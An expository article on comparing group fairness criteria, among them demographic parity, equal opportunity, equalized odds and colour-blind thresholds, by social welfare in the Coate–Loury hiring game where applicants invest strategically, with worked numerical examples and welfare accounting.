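# Comparing group fairness criteria by social welfare when applicants respond strategically

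## The hiring game and the fairness criteria

Group fairness criteria are statistical requirements on how a decision rule treats groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. An employer, university or bank that screens applicants with a score can satisfy one criterion by accepting the same share of every group, and another by accepting the same share of qualified applicants from every group. Computer scientists usually compare the criteria on a fixed set of applicants. Economists who study hiring point out that people study or train partly because employers reward it, so a new rule changes who is qualified as well as who is accepted. Researchers can therefore compare the criteria by social welfare, which here means applicants' gains from acceptance minus their costs, plus the firm's profit, once applicants and the firm have adjusted to the rule.

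Most of this work uses the same small game between applicants and a firm. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) gave the game its standard form, though the ideas behind it are about twenty years older.

### Where the question came from

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described how employers can treat groups differently without ill will towards any of them. Employers see only a noisy measure of a worker's skill, so their best estimate combines the worker's own result with the average of the worker's group, and gives the average more weight when the measure is noisier. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give an example in which half the men and half the women are qualified, but the test is less reliable for women. A man with a good result has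 an 80% chance of being qualified, while a woman with a good result has only a 60% chance. If a bad hire costs the firm twice what a good hire earns it, the firm needs a worker to have at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. It therefore hires the men with good results and none of the women.

Phelps took the difference between the groups as given. Arrow (1971) did not assume one in *The Theory of Discrimination*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1973. In his model, workers must invest to acquire skill. If employers expect few workers in a group to be skilled, they offer its members lower wages for skilled work. Those workers then have little reason to acquire the skill, so the expectation comes true even if the groups started out identical. Economists often cite the two papers together, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative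 Action*, stress that inequality has a different source in each.

Coate and Loury turned Arrow's idea into a fully specified game. They held wages fixed, reasoning that unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, and let employers discriminate in whom they assign to the better job. In their model, a government requirement to fill the better job at equal rates from both groups sometimes ends the stereotype. In other cases it leads to what they call a patronizing equilibrium, where one group faces a lower standard and invests less as a result.

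Computer scientists approached the subject through prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two of the criteria below, equalized odds and equal opportunity, and tested them on FICO credit scores. They treated each person's qualification as unaffected by the decision rule. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017) added a fairness constraint on hiring to a dynamic model of statistical discrimination. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, combined the two lines of work. They used a trained classifier to supply the score in Coate and Loury's game, then calculated the equilibrium welfare and qualification gap between groups under each criterion.

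### Moves and payoffs

Every applicant belongs to one of two groups, and the firm can see which. The game then runs as follows.

1. Chance gives each applicant a cost c of becoming qualified. The cost may be money, time or effort, and it varies from person to person. G(c) denotes the share of a group whose cost is c or less.
2. Each applicant, knowing c, decides whether to pay it. Those who pay are qualified. The share of a group that does so is its qualification rate, π.
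3. Each applicant produces a score θ between 0 and 1, from a test, an interview or a classifier. The firm sees the score and the group but not the qualification itself.
4. The firm accepts or rejects.

An accepted applicant receives a reward ω, qualified or not, and a rejected one receives nothing. Becoming qualified lowers an applicant's payoff by c, whether or not the firm accepts them. The firm gains v_q when it accepts a qualified applicant, loses v_u when it accepts an unqualified one, and gets nothing when it rejects someone. Coate and Loury have in mind investments such as working hard at school or developing good work habits, made long before the employer and the worker meet. In this basic version, applicants cannot fake their scores.

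A score θ occurs with frequency f_q(θ) among qualified applicants and f_u(θ) among unqualified ones. The standard assumption is that the ratio f_q(θ)/f_u(θ) rises with θ, so a higher score always makes qualification more likely. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Fang and Moro note that the assumption loses no generality, because one can always relabel the scores in the order of that ratio. Under this assumption, a sensible firm accepts everyone above some threshold and nobody below it.

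The following example is invented and simple enough to check by hand. Let ω = 1, and let the firm gain as much from hiring a qualified applicant as it loses from hiring an unqualified one. In both groups, a fifth of applicants can qualify at a cost of 0.25, two fifths at 0.42 and two fifths at 0.60. A qualified applicant scores above a threshold t with probability 1 − t², and an unqualified applicant does so with probability (1 − t)². The groups differ only in their label.

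### The two best responses

Start with the firm at the last step. It believes that a share π of the applicant's group is qualified, and it sees the score θ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this applicant is qualified is

p = π f_q(θ) / [π f_q(θ) + (1 − π) f_u(θ)].

Accepting pays when p·v_q is at least (1 − p)·v_u. Putting in the expression for p and rearranging gives the condition

f_q(θ)/f_u(θ) ≥ [(1 − π)/π] · [v_u/v_q].

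The left side rises with the score, so the condition sets a threshold t. The right side falls as π rises, so a firm sets a lower threshold for a group when it believes more of the group is qualified. In the example the formula reduces to t = 1 − π. A firm that believes 60% of a group is qualified accepts scores above 0.4, while a firm that believes 20% is qualified accepts only scores above 0.8.

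Now the applicants, who decide earlier but anticipate the threshold. Let F_q(t) and F_u(t) be the shares of qualified and unqualified applicants who score below t. Qualifying brings an expected payoff of ω[1 − F_q(t)] − c, and not qualifying brings ω[1 − F_u(t)]. An applicant therefore qualifies if

c ≤ ω[F_u(t) − F_q(t)],

and the group's qualification rate is

π = G(ω[F_u(t) − F_q(t)]).

The right side of the inequality is the incentive to qualify. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, write it as the reward times the difference between a qualified and an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance, which ties it directly to the fairness criteria. There is no incentive when the threshold is 0, because the firm accepts everybody, or when it is 1, because the firm accepts practically nobody. The incentive is largest at the threshold where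 a score is equally likely to come from a qualified and an unqualified applicant. In the example it equals 2t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 0.5.

### Why there can be several equilibria

The equilibria can be shown on a graph with the threshold on the horizontal axis and the qualification rate on the vertical axis. The firm's best responses form a downward-sloping curve, because the firm sets a lower threshold when it believes more of the group is qualified. The applicants' best responses form a hump that starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero as the threshold increases. Komiyama and Shimao call these the firm-response and applicant-response curves. Each point where they cross is an equilibrium for a group, because the firm's belief about the group is correct given its threshold and the threshold is the most profitable one given that belief.

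The firm's falling curve can cross the hump more than once. If everyone's cost is positive, the bottom right corner is always a crossing, because a firm that expects nobody to be qualified accepts nobody, and then nobody qualifies. Coate and Loury prove that, if the curves are smooth and the score never fully reveals whether an applicant is qualified, there are at least two further crossings whenever the hump rises above the firm's curve anywhere. This happens if the reward ω, or the firm's gain relative to its loss, is large enough.

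In the example, suppose the firm believes that 60% of a group is qualified. It sets the threshold at 0.4, and the incentive to qualify is 0.48. Everyone with a cost of 0.25 or 0.42 then qualifies, which makes 60% of the group, as the firm believed. If the firm instead believes that 20% is qualified, it sets the threshold at 0.8 and the incentive drops to 0.32. Only the fifth of the group with the lowest cost then qualifies, so this belief is also correct.

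The firm's initial belief determines which of the two equilibria a group reaches. If the firm starts out believing that 31% of the group qualify and revises this after seeing how many do, the rate jumps to 60%, but if it starts at 29%, the rate falls to 20%. A third crossing, at 30%, is unstable because even the smallest misjudgement by the firm moves the group away from it, and Coate and Loury do not treat such crossings as a basis for lasting discrimination. Fang and Moro attribute the multiple equilibria to an effect that applicants ignore. Someone who qualifies improves the firm's opinion of the whole group, which makes it easier for other members to be accepted, but is not compensated for this.

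The equilibrium is discriminatory when one group is at the 60% crossing and the other at 20%. The firm correctly believes that the second group is less qualified, but this is because the firm's own threshold discourages that group. An outside observer with good data would find the firm's statistics accurate and could easily attribute the gap to an inherent difference, which does not exist in this model. One employer among many could not fix the problem alone, since workers do not know in advance which employer they will meet and would not change their plans for just one.

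The crossing with more qualified applicants is better for both sides because applicants face a lower threshold and the firm draws from a better pool. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that the advantaged group would lose nothing if the other group moved to this crossing, because the groups do not affect each other in this version of the game. A fairness requirement links the two thresholds, so the groups now affect each other. It may also leave several equilibria, in which case the ranking of criteria depends on which one the analyst picks.

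### The criteria

The table shows the example's discriminatory equilibrium with 1,000 applicants in each group. Group A faces a threshold of 0.4 and group B a threshold of 0.8.

| | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 504 | 96 | 144 | 256 |
| Group B | 72 | 128 | 32 | 768 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the firm accepts, which is 64.8% in group A (648 of 1,000) and 10.4% in group B (104 of 1,000). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's qualified applicants that the firm accepts, which is 84% in group A (504 of 600) and 36% in group B (72 of 200). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group's unqualified applicants that the firm accepts, which is 36% in group A and 4% in group B. In this notation, the incentive to qualify is ω × (TPR − FPR).

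With these rates the criteria are short to state.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates across groups. The "80% rule" in US employment guidelines is a looser relative, under which one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other's.
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates, and nothing about unqualified applicants.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
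- **The colour-blind rule** sets one threshold for everyone and ignores group membership.

The benchmark for all four is the unconstrained rule, which maximizes the firm's profit when it may use group membership however it likes. Some papers call this rule laissez-faire. The table shows one of its equilibria.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A firm can satisfy demographic parity by selecting carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' qualification rates differ, whereas the other two criteria always permit one. Both objections take the qualification rates as given, but in the hiring game those rates depend partly on the firm's choices. This weakens the second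 objection in particular, because a regulator may hope the rule will remove the gap in qualification rates.

Coate and Loury studied demographic parity for a practical reason. They considered a colour-blind requirement the simplest remedy, but to enforce it a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw about each applicant. Demographic parity is much easier to check because the regulator only has to compare acceptance rates. Criteria based on error rates fall somewhere in between in difficulty, because the regulator needs to know which applicants were qualified, even among those the firm rejected.

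### Three disparities

A gap between groups can be a gap in selection rates, in error rates or in qualification rates, and closing one does not close the others. An identity connects them:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Suppose for now that the qualification rates in the example are fixed at 60% for group A and 20% for group B. If the firm must be colour-blind, its best single threshold is 0.6, which gives both groups a TPR of 64% and an FPR of 16%. The rule therefore also meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. The error rates match because the score is equally informative about the two groups; if it were noisier for one of them, a common threshold would generally give the groups different error rates. The firm still accepts 44.8% of group A and 25.6% of group B, only because a larger share of group A is qualified.

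Under demographic parity, the firm does best with thresholds of about 0.71 for group A and 0.52 for group B, and accepts 33% of each group. This removes the gap in selection rates but creates a gap in error rates in the other direction. A qualified member of group A now has a 49% chance of acceptance, compared with 73% for a qualified member of group B.

Patty and Penn observe that a qualified applicant may care most about the TPR, while a firm may care most about the share of its accepted applicants who are qualified. In the table, that share is 78% for group A and 69% for group B. Predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. A well-known impossibility theorem from 2016 shows that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same qualification rate. Penn and Patty respond that qualification rates can change. They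 show that a designer who is allowed to attach different rewards to acceptance for the two groups can equalize those rates and satisfy both criteria, but the same decision then has different consequences for each group.

Firms set the other two gaps directly, but the gap in qualification rates results from the applicants' choices. Komiyama and Shimao use the word "disparity" for this gap alone, so demographic parity can hold exactly in their model while the disparity they report is large.

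## How each criterion changes the incentive to qualify

The incentive to qualify is ω × (TPR − FPR), so the incentives of groups A and B differ by

ω × [(TPR_A − TPR_B) − (FPR_A − FPR_B)].

Each fairness criterion restricts differences between groups' incentives to qualify in its own way, and some still allow a gap. When groups have the same distribution of costs, their qualification rates can differ only if their incentives differ, so any gap in those rates comes from the firm's rule.

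### Equalized odds

Equalized odds sets both differences to zero. Komiyama and Shimao prove in two lines that it also removes the gap in qualification rates:

1. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, then ω × (TPR − FPR) is the same for both.
2. Each group's qualification rate is π = G(ω × (TPR − FPR)), and G is the same for both, so π_A = π_B.

The proof does not depend on the firm's beliefs or on how the groups started out, so it covers every equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) connect equal error rates to envy-freeness, a welfare concept, and give conditions under which the two coincide. Intuitively, if qualified applicants are accepted at the same rate in both groups, and so are unqualified applicants, no applicant has reason to prefer the other group's treatment.

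On a fixed set of applicants, equalized odds usually conflicts with demographic parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that equal error rates produce equal selection rates only under an extra condition. With common error rates, the gap in selection rates is (π_A − π_B) × (TPR − FPR), where π_A and π_B are the groups' qualification rates. The gap disappears if those rates are equal or if decisions are unrelated to qualification. In the hiring game with equal costs, applicants' choices make the qualification rates equal, so equalized odds also produces demographic parity and predictive parity.

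The theorem does not determine how high the common rate will be. In the example where 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified and the score is equally informative about both, equalized odds makes the firm use one threshold, set according to the average qualification rate. If the groups are equally large, the average is 40%, the threshold is 0.6 and the incentive is 0.48, so 60% of both groups qualify. If group A makes up only a fifth of applicants, the average is 28%, the threshold is 0.72 and the incentive is 0.40. That is too little for anyone with a cost of 0.42, so group A's rate drops to 20%, the same as group B's. Coate and Loury similarly warn that demographic parity can end a stereotype by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

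### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity removes only the difference in true positive rates. If the firm accepts more of the unqualified applicants in one group, members of that group gain less from qualifying.

Whether this happens depends on the score. If the score is equally informative about both groups, the most profitable way to reach a given TPR is to use the same threshold for both, which also equalizes the false positive rates. Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, proves that in this case equal opportunity rules out every discriminatory equilibrium in Coate and Loury's game. The result holds even if some of the applicant's features reveal group membership, as long as the features that predict qualification do so equally well in both groups. Komiyama and Shimao remark that equal opportunity can leave a gap in qualification rates, which is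 compatible with Zhu's result because they let the quality of the score differ between groups.

For a case where it does differ, suppose that one in five of group B's scores is a random number unrelated to qualification. Group A's scores are as before, costs are the same in both groups and the groups are equally large. At a threshold t, the incentive is still 2t(1 − t) for group A but only 1.6t(1 − t) for group B. Under equal opportunity there is an equilibrium with these values:

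| | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Incentive | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.64 | 59% | 13% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Group B | 0.60 | 59% | 21% | 0.38 | 20% |

Under equal opportunity, the firm accepts qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate, yet three times as many members of group A qualify. The criterion still helps group B here, because without any requirement the firm would set group B's threshold so high that none of its members would qualify.

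Zhu also proposes a way to enforce a criterion based on error rates. A regulator cannot see which rejected applicants were qualified, but a firm that uses machine learning has a predicted probability that each applicant is qualified, even the rejected ones. The regulator can calculate a group's expected TPR by adding up these probabilities for its accepted applicants and dividing by the total for all its applicants. The regulator doesn't need to know applicants' costs or the firm's payoffs, but the predictions must be accurate for each group. Zhu first assumes that they are and then allows for small errors.

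### Demographic parity

The selection rate can be written as

FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity makes this sum equal across groups, but its parts can differ. In the original example, where the score is equally informative, 60% of a group qualify at a threshold of 0.4 and 20% at a threshold of 0.24. The firm accepts about 65% of applicants in either case, because the second group's higher false positive rate offsets its smaller share of qualified members.

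The effect of demographic parity on incentives depends on the initial thresholds. Lowering a group's threshold reduces its incentive to qualify only when the threshold is already below the level at which the incentive peaks. Burke, in *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies*, reports the view of Warut Khern-am-nuai, an information systems researcher at McGill University, that a lower threshold for women would give them less reason to become qualified. This is right only if their threshold starts below that peak. In the discriminatory equilibrium of the example, group B's threshold of 0.8 is far above the peak at 0.5. Demographic parity lowers it to 0.52, which raises the incentive from 0.32 to 0.50.

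Parity also raises group A's threshold, to about 0.71. Once applicants respond, group B's qualification rate rises to 60%. Group A's incentive is now 0.41, just short of the 0.42 that its middle-cost members need, so its rate falls to 20% and the gap between the groups reverses. If the firm then updates its beliefs and swaps the thresholds, the gap reverses again.

Coate and Loury give a condition that guarantees a better result when the score is equally informative about both groups. Let ρ(t) be the selection rate at threshold t after applicants have adjusted to it:

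ρ(t) = FPR(t) + G(ω[TPR(t) − FPR(t)]) × [TPR(t) − FPR(t)].

If the selection rate ρ always falls as the threshold rises, every equilibrium under demographic parity has equal qualification rates across groups. Each selection rate then corresponds to only one threshold, so groups with equal selection rates must face the same threshold. They therefore have the same incentive to qualify and do so at the same rate.

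A higher threshold has two effects on ρ. It excludes some applicants who would have passed before, which always lowers the selection rate. It also changes how many people qualify. Above the peak, a higher threshold discourages applicants, so both effects lower ρ. Below the peak, it encourages them, and ρ may rise if enough additional people qualify. Coate and Loury's condition therefore only has to be checked below the peak, where it amounts to

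f_u / (f_u − f_q) > d[c·G(c)]/dc,

with the right side evaluated at a cost equal to the incentive. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, the inequality holds whenever the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified applicants as among qualified ones. It also holds whenever the largest possible incentive is below the average cost. For exponentially distributed costs, the first limit is about 8.4 instead of two, and the second is the same.

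Coate and Loury draw a rough rule of thumb from these cases, which is that demographic parity will remove the gap if the score is a relatively weak indicator of who is qualified, or if the average applicant would find qualifying a poor investment even with the strongest possible incentive. A weak test helps because moving the threshold then has little effect on the incentive, so the first effect dominates.

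The running example meets neither requirement. Only unqualified applicants receive a score of zero, and the average cost of 0.458 is below the largest incentive of 0.5. As the threshold rises past 0.3, the share of qualified applicants jumps from 20% to 60%, and the selection rate rises from 57% to 74%. When the condition fails, demographic parity may still work, but for some payoffs and group sizes a patronizing equilibrium also exists, especially if the disadvantaged group is small.

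### The colour-blind rule

Coate and Loury expected a colour-blind rule to give both groups the same incentive, and in their model it does, because the score is equally informative about both. With a trained classifier, the incentives can easily differ. Burke mentions a hiring algorithm that Amazon scrapped in 2018 after finding it biased against women, and warns that a system with no direct information on gender can still mark applicants down for traits correlated with gender.

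Komiyama and Shimao construct two counterexamples. In the first, majority applicants' scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for unqualified applicants and 1 for qualified ones. In a very small minority, both distributions are shifted up by 10 points. The firm sees one mixed pool that consists almost entirely of the majority, so it sets its threshold near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, qualifying raises a majority applicant's chance of acceptance from 31% to 69%. Practically everyone in the minority passes either way, so almost nobody there has a reason to qualify. Even a much smaller shift of 1 point reduces the gain from 38 percentage points to 24. A downward shift can also weaken the incentive by making acceptance unlikely for everyone in the group.

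In the second counterexample, the score is noisier for one group, with a standard deviation of 10 compared with 1 for the other. In both groups, qualified applicants again score one point higher on average than unqualified ones. With the threshold midway between the two averages, qualifying raises the chance of acceptance by 38 percentage points in the less noisy group but by only 4 in the noisier one, which is the largest increase any threshold can give that group.

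A firm that may use group membership can correct the shifted score and restore the full incentive with a separate threshold, which in the first case would be 10.5 for the minority. Separate thresholds cannot restore the full incentive when one group's score is noisier, because that score lacks the necessary information. The firm would need a better measure for that group, or it could equalize incentives by using the other group's score less effectively.

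### How post-processing reaches equalized odds

Equalized odds requires the second option when one group's score is noisier. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this without retraining the model. Their method, called post-processing, bases each decision only on the existing score, the applicant's group and possibly a random draw. The firm needs past data on scores, groups and qualifications to work out the adjustment. After that, it needs only each applicant's score and group.

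A group's ROC curve plots its TPR against its FPR at every possible threshold. By choosing at random between two thresholds, or between a threshold and a coin toss, the firm can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal where TPR equals FPR, but it cannot get above the curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so the firm has to find the best point it can reach for both. If the model gives only a yes or a no, the problem has four unknowns, the probabilities of accepting an applicant after each answer in each group, and Hardt and colleagues solve it as a linear program. Equal opportunity is less demanding because the firm can satisfy it with a separate threshold for each group and no randomization.

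If one group's curve lies below the other's throughout, the best common point is on the lower curve, so the better-predicted group loses accuracy. In the earlier case where a fifth of group B's scores are random, a firm that starts with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups accepts 75% of qualified and 25% of unqualified applicants in group A, compared with 70% and 30% in group B. To equalize the rates, it can keep the threshold for four-fifths of group A and decide the rest by coin toss. Correct decisions in group A then fall from 75% to 70%, and nothing changes for group B.

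Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost, because it gives the firm a reason to collect data that predict the second group better. But qualified members of group A bear part of the cost, because they are now less likely to be accepted. Their group's incentive drops from 0.50 to 0.40, and members with a cost of 0.42 stop qualifying, which leaves at most 20% of either group qualified. The firm responds to the weaker pool by raising the threshold on the noisier score to 0.875. The incentive then falls to 0.175, and nobody in either group qualifies. The example exaggerates the collapse because it has only three cost levels, but the largest incentive the firm can offer group A falls in any such case.

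A post-processing adjustment that equalizes TPR and FPR across groups remains valid when applicants respond, provided that the score still relates to qualification as before. TPR is measured only among qualified applicants and FPR only among unqualified ones, so neither depends on the share of applicants who qualify. Thresholds chosen for demographic parity, however, need recalculating whenever qualification rates change.

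### Strategic best-response fairness

*Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning* (Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues, 2025) makes equal behaviour itself a fairness criterion. It considers groups that start out identical and receive the same payoffs under the same conditions. An algorithm is strategic best-response fair if these groups also behave identically in equilibrium, even when the algorithm has learned from biased data. In the hiring game, this means the groups qualify at equal rates.

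Most fair-learning algorithms constrain predictions without accounting for how people respond. *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier presentation of the work, concluded that many of them fail the test. Colour-blind algorithms and those based on demographic parity are not guaranteed to pass in general, for the reasons above. Equal opportunity passes if the score is equally informative about both groups. Equalized odds passes without that condition. *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions*, a summary of related research, names it as the exception among existing approaches but adds that many practical settings rule out algorithms of this kind. Post-processing, for instance, can treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which an employer may find hard to defend.

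The algorithm proposed in the summary does not need to use the sensitive variable explicitly. Burke describes it as suppressing the relationships between group membership and the other variables before making a prediction. This should help with a shifted score, but it is harder to see how it could help with a noisier one, since removing a relationship adds no information about who is qualified.

Strategic best-response fairness also shares a limitation with the theorem on equalized odds. A firm that accepts everyone, or no one, meets the criterion because it gives both groups zero incentive to qualify.

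### Groups with different costs

Shimao and colleagues' definition covers only groups that start out identical, but groups often differ. One group may have had worse schools, for example, so its members need more time or money to reach the same standard. Equalized odds still gives both groups the same incentive to qualify, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group will find it sufficient.

The next table uses the same example with different costs, now spread evenly between 0 and 0.7 in group A and between 0 and 0.9 in group B. The groups are equally large and the score is equally informative about both, so the colour-blind rule and equal opportunity have the same outcome as equalized odds. Each cell gives group A first.

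| Rule | Thresholds | Incentives | Qualified | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.455 / 0.495 | 65% / 55% | 72% / 57% |
| Equalized odds | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.477 / 0.477 | 68% / 53% | 69% / 62% |
| Demographic parity | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.494 / 0.451 | 71% / 50% | 66% / 66% |

Both requirements bring the selection rates closer together and push the qualification rates further apart. The unconstrained firm sets a stricter threshold for group B, which gives group B the stronger incentive because both thresholds are below the peak. Equalized odds removes this difference, and demographic parity reverses it. Coate and Loury found the same effect for a modest requirement that only narrows the gap in selection rates. The gap in qualification rates must widen if both thresholds start below the peak, but it narrows if both start above it.

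Equal qualification rates would require a stronger incentive for group B than for group A, which equalized odds does not allow. No threshold gives an incentive above 0.5, so at most 56% of group B will qualify unless the reward for acceptance also rises. Penn and Patty propose letting rewards differ by group. If the reward were 29% higher for group B, its members would face the same choice as members of group A, and 65% of each group would qualify under the unconstrained rule. Coate and Loury also consider it more reliable to reward disadvantaged workers directly for advancing than to make employers promote them, because employers could meet a promotion quota by lowering the standard.

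## How to count social welfare

A firm that lowers its hiring standard for one group, or pays that group more, helps some people and hurts others. Comparing such rules requires a common measure of the gains and losses. In the hiring game, this is usually the sum of the applicants' and the firm's payoffs at an equilibrium.

### The sum for one group

Welfare per member of a group is

W = ω[π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR] − C + [π × TPR × v_q − (1 − π) × FPR × v_u].

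The first term is the reward for acceptance times the selection rate. C is the investment cost averaged over everyone in the group, including those who do not invest. The last bracket is the firm's profit. If groups A and B make up shares λ_A and λ_B of all applicants, welfare per applicant is λ_A × W_A + λ_B × W_B.

If costs are spread evenly between c_min and c_max, C equals π × c_min + π² × (c_max − c_min)/2. Komiyama and Shimao's printed formula adds the cost term where it should subtract it, and omits the division by the width of the cost range. If applicants can also fake their scores, C includes their cost of faking.

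The next table applies the formula to the discriminatory equilibrium of the running example, with the firm's gain and loss both set to 1.

| | Reward | Investment cost | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.648 | 0.218 | 0.360 | 0.790 |
| Group B | 0.104 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.094 |

With equally large groups, welfare is 0.442 per applicant. Moving group B to group A's equilibrium would add 0.348.

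The sum has to be calculated after applicants respond. Accepting an applicant who has a chance p of being qualified adds ω + p × v_q − (1 − p) × v_u to welfare. The firm counts only the last two terms, so it is stricter than a planner who maximizes the sum while treating qualifications as fixed. In the example, each accepted applicant adds 2p, which is never negative, so a planner who took group A's 60% qualification rate as given would accept everyone and expect welfare of 0.98. But nobody would qualify if everyone were accepted, so welfare would drop to zero.

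Applicants ignore the firm's profit when they decide whether to qualify. At group A's threshold, each additional qualified applicant raises expected profit by TPR × v_q + FPR × v_u, or 1.2. Applicants whose cost of qualifying is 0.60 stay unqualified because they would gain only 0.48, even though they and the firm together would gain 1.68.

### Wages, alternatives and people outside the game

Part of the reward ω is a wage, which the firm pays. Suppose a worker produces y, earns a wage w and could earn b elsewhere. The worker gains w − b from the job and the firm gains y − w, so together they gain y − b. The wage cancels out because it is a transfer from the firm to the worker. For a given set of hires, a higher wage doesn't change the sum, though it may change who qualifies and whom the firm accepts. An analyst counts the wage twice by adding it to the worker's gain without deducting it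 from the firm's.

The effect of an unqualified hire (a false positive) on social welfare depends on the values chosen for ω and v_u. In a simulation based on US survey data, Komiyama and Shimao set both at $6,036, the difference between two average incomes. An unqualified hire then costs the firm exactly what the applicant gains, so it adds nothing to the sum, while a qualified hire adds $12,493. False positives therefore affect welfare in that simulation only through the incentive to qualify. If the applicant's gain were half as large, each unqualified hire would reduce the sum by $3,018.

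Komiyama and Shimao intend ω to be the gap between the firm's salary and the minimum wage an applicant could get elsewhere. The size of this gap can change which rule produces more welfare. Suppose the same people are qualified under two rules, and the firm gains $10,000 from each qualified hire and loses $10,000 on each unqualified one. A strict rule accepts 38 qualified and 2 unqualified applicants, for a profit of $360,000. A lenient rule accepts 45 qualified and 15 unqualified applicants, for a profit of $300,000. If the job pays $8,000 more than the alternative, total welfare (profit plus the accepted applicants' wage gains) is higher under the lenient rule, at $780,000 against $680,000. If it pays only $2,000 more, total welfare is higher under the strict rule, at $440,000 against $420,000.

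Applicants may also differ in their outside options. When other employers value the same qualification, a qualified applicant loses less if this firm rejects them, and applicants have a reason to invest in it that does not depend on this firm's rule.

The basic sum counts only the applicants and the firm. But a hospital that hires an unqualified nurse also harms patients. If patients lose h for each such hire, the loss in the sum becomes v_u + h, although the hospital still sets its threshold by v_u alone. Criteria that raise the false positive rate then do worse in the comparison.

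Benefits to later generations, by contrast, favour rules that lead more people to qualify. Suppose qualified parents make it easier for their children to qualify, and that this is worth k per qualified parent. If k is 0.4, a rule with welfare of 0.46 and a 50% qualification rate ties with a rule that has welfare of 0.50 and a 40% rate. The basic game sets k to zero, but whether it is as large as 0.4 is an empirical question.

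### Weights for groups and for income

In a plain sum, a dollar of profit also counts as much as a dollar paid to a poor applicant. Economists often assume that money matters less to people who have more of it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $5,000 is worth over four times as much to someone with $20,000 as to someone with $100,000. The right weight on profit then depends on who receives it, which could be wealthy shareholders, members of a pension fund or, at a public university, taxpayers.

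One can include such judgements by multiplying each group's gains, and the firm's profit, by separate weights. Viviano and Bradic (2020) point out in *Fair Policy Targeting* that a plain sum already weights each group by its size, which gives a minority little influence. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of applicants, and a new rule raises its members' welfare by 0.20 each and lowers group A's by 0.03 each. The plain sum falls by 0.007, but a weighted sum rises if a gain to group B counts at least 1.4 times as much as an equal gain to group A.

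Viviano and Bradic prefer not to fix the weights in advance, because weights are hard to justify to the public. They first look for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available policy makes one group better off without making the other worse off. In their setting, each of these policies maximizes a weighted sum of the two groups' welfare for some pair of weights. The policymaker then picks the fairest one by whatever measure of fairness she prefers. Considering only Pareto optimal policies excludes solutions such as giving a benefit to nobody, which would make the groups perfectly equal. The choice still implies weights, but the measure of fairness determines them.

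### Parity as a hidden weight

Fairness criteria imply weights too. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) show in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* that a firm maximizing profit under demographic parity makes the same decisions as one maximizing a mixture of profit and a particular welfare measure. This measure counts accepting a member of the disadvantaged group as a benefit and accepting a member of the advantaged group as a harm. The more strictly the firm must equalize selection rates, the more weight the mixture gives to welfare.

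The weights arise because the parity constraint requires the firm to accept more of group B whenever it accepts more of group A. This affects its decisions in the same way as a charge on each acceptance in A and a bonus for each acceptance in B. If μ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, the charge is μ/λ_A and the bonus is μ/λ_B, so the bonus is nine times the charge if group B is a tenth of applicants.

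In the running example with equally large groups and qualification rates fixed at 60% and 20%, demographic parity leads to thresholds of about 0.71 and 0.52. The last applicant accepted from group A has a 79% chance of being qualified and brings an expected profit of 0.57. The last one accepted from group B has a 21% chance and brings an expected loss of 0.57. Parity thus works like a bonus of 0.57 for each member of group B and an equal charge for each member of group A. Under equal opportunity, the bonus and charge would be proportional to each applicant's chance of being qualified.

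It would be odd to defend these weights as a judgement about what people need, since nobody chose them and they depend on the firm's payoffs, the accuracy of the score and the sizes of the groups. A negative weight on advantaged applicants would treat their getting a job as a harm in itself, which few people would accept. When the number of places is fixed, though, only the difference between the weights matters, so both can be positive. The weights also change as applicants respond. If the groups come to qualify at equal rates and the score is equally informative about both, the firm accepts equal shares without being required to, and the hidden weight is zero.

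*Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, poses the reverse problem of finding the welfare weights that would make a given allocation the best. A regulator could work out the weights that a fairness criterion implies and decide whether they are defensible.

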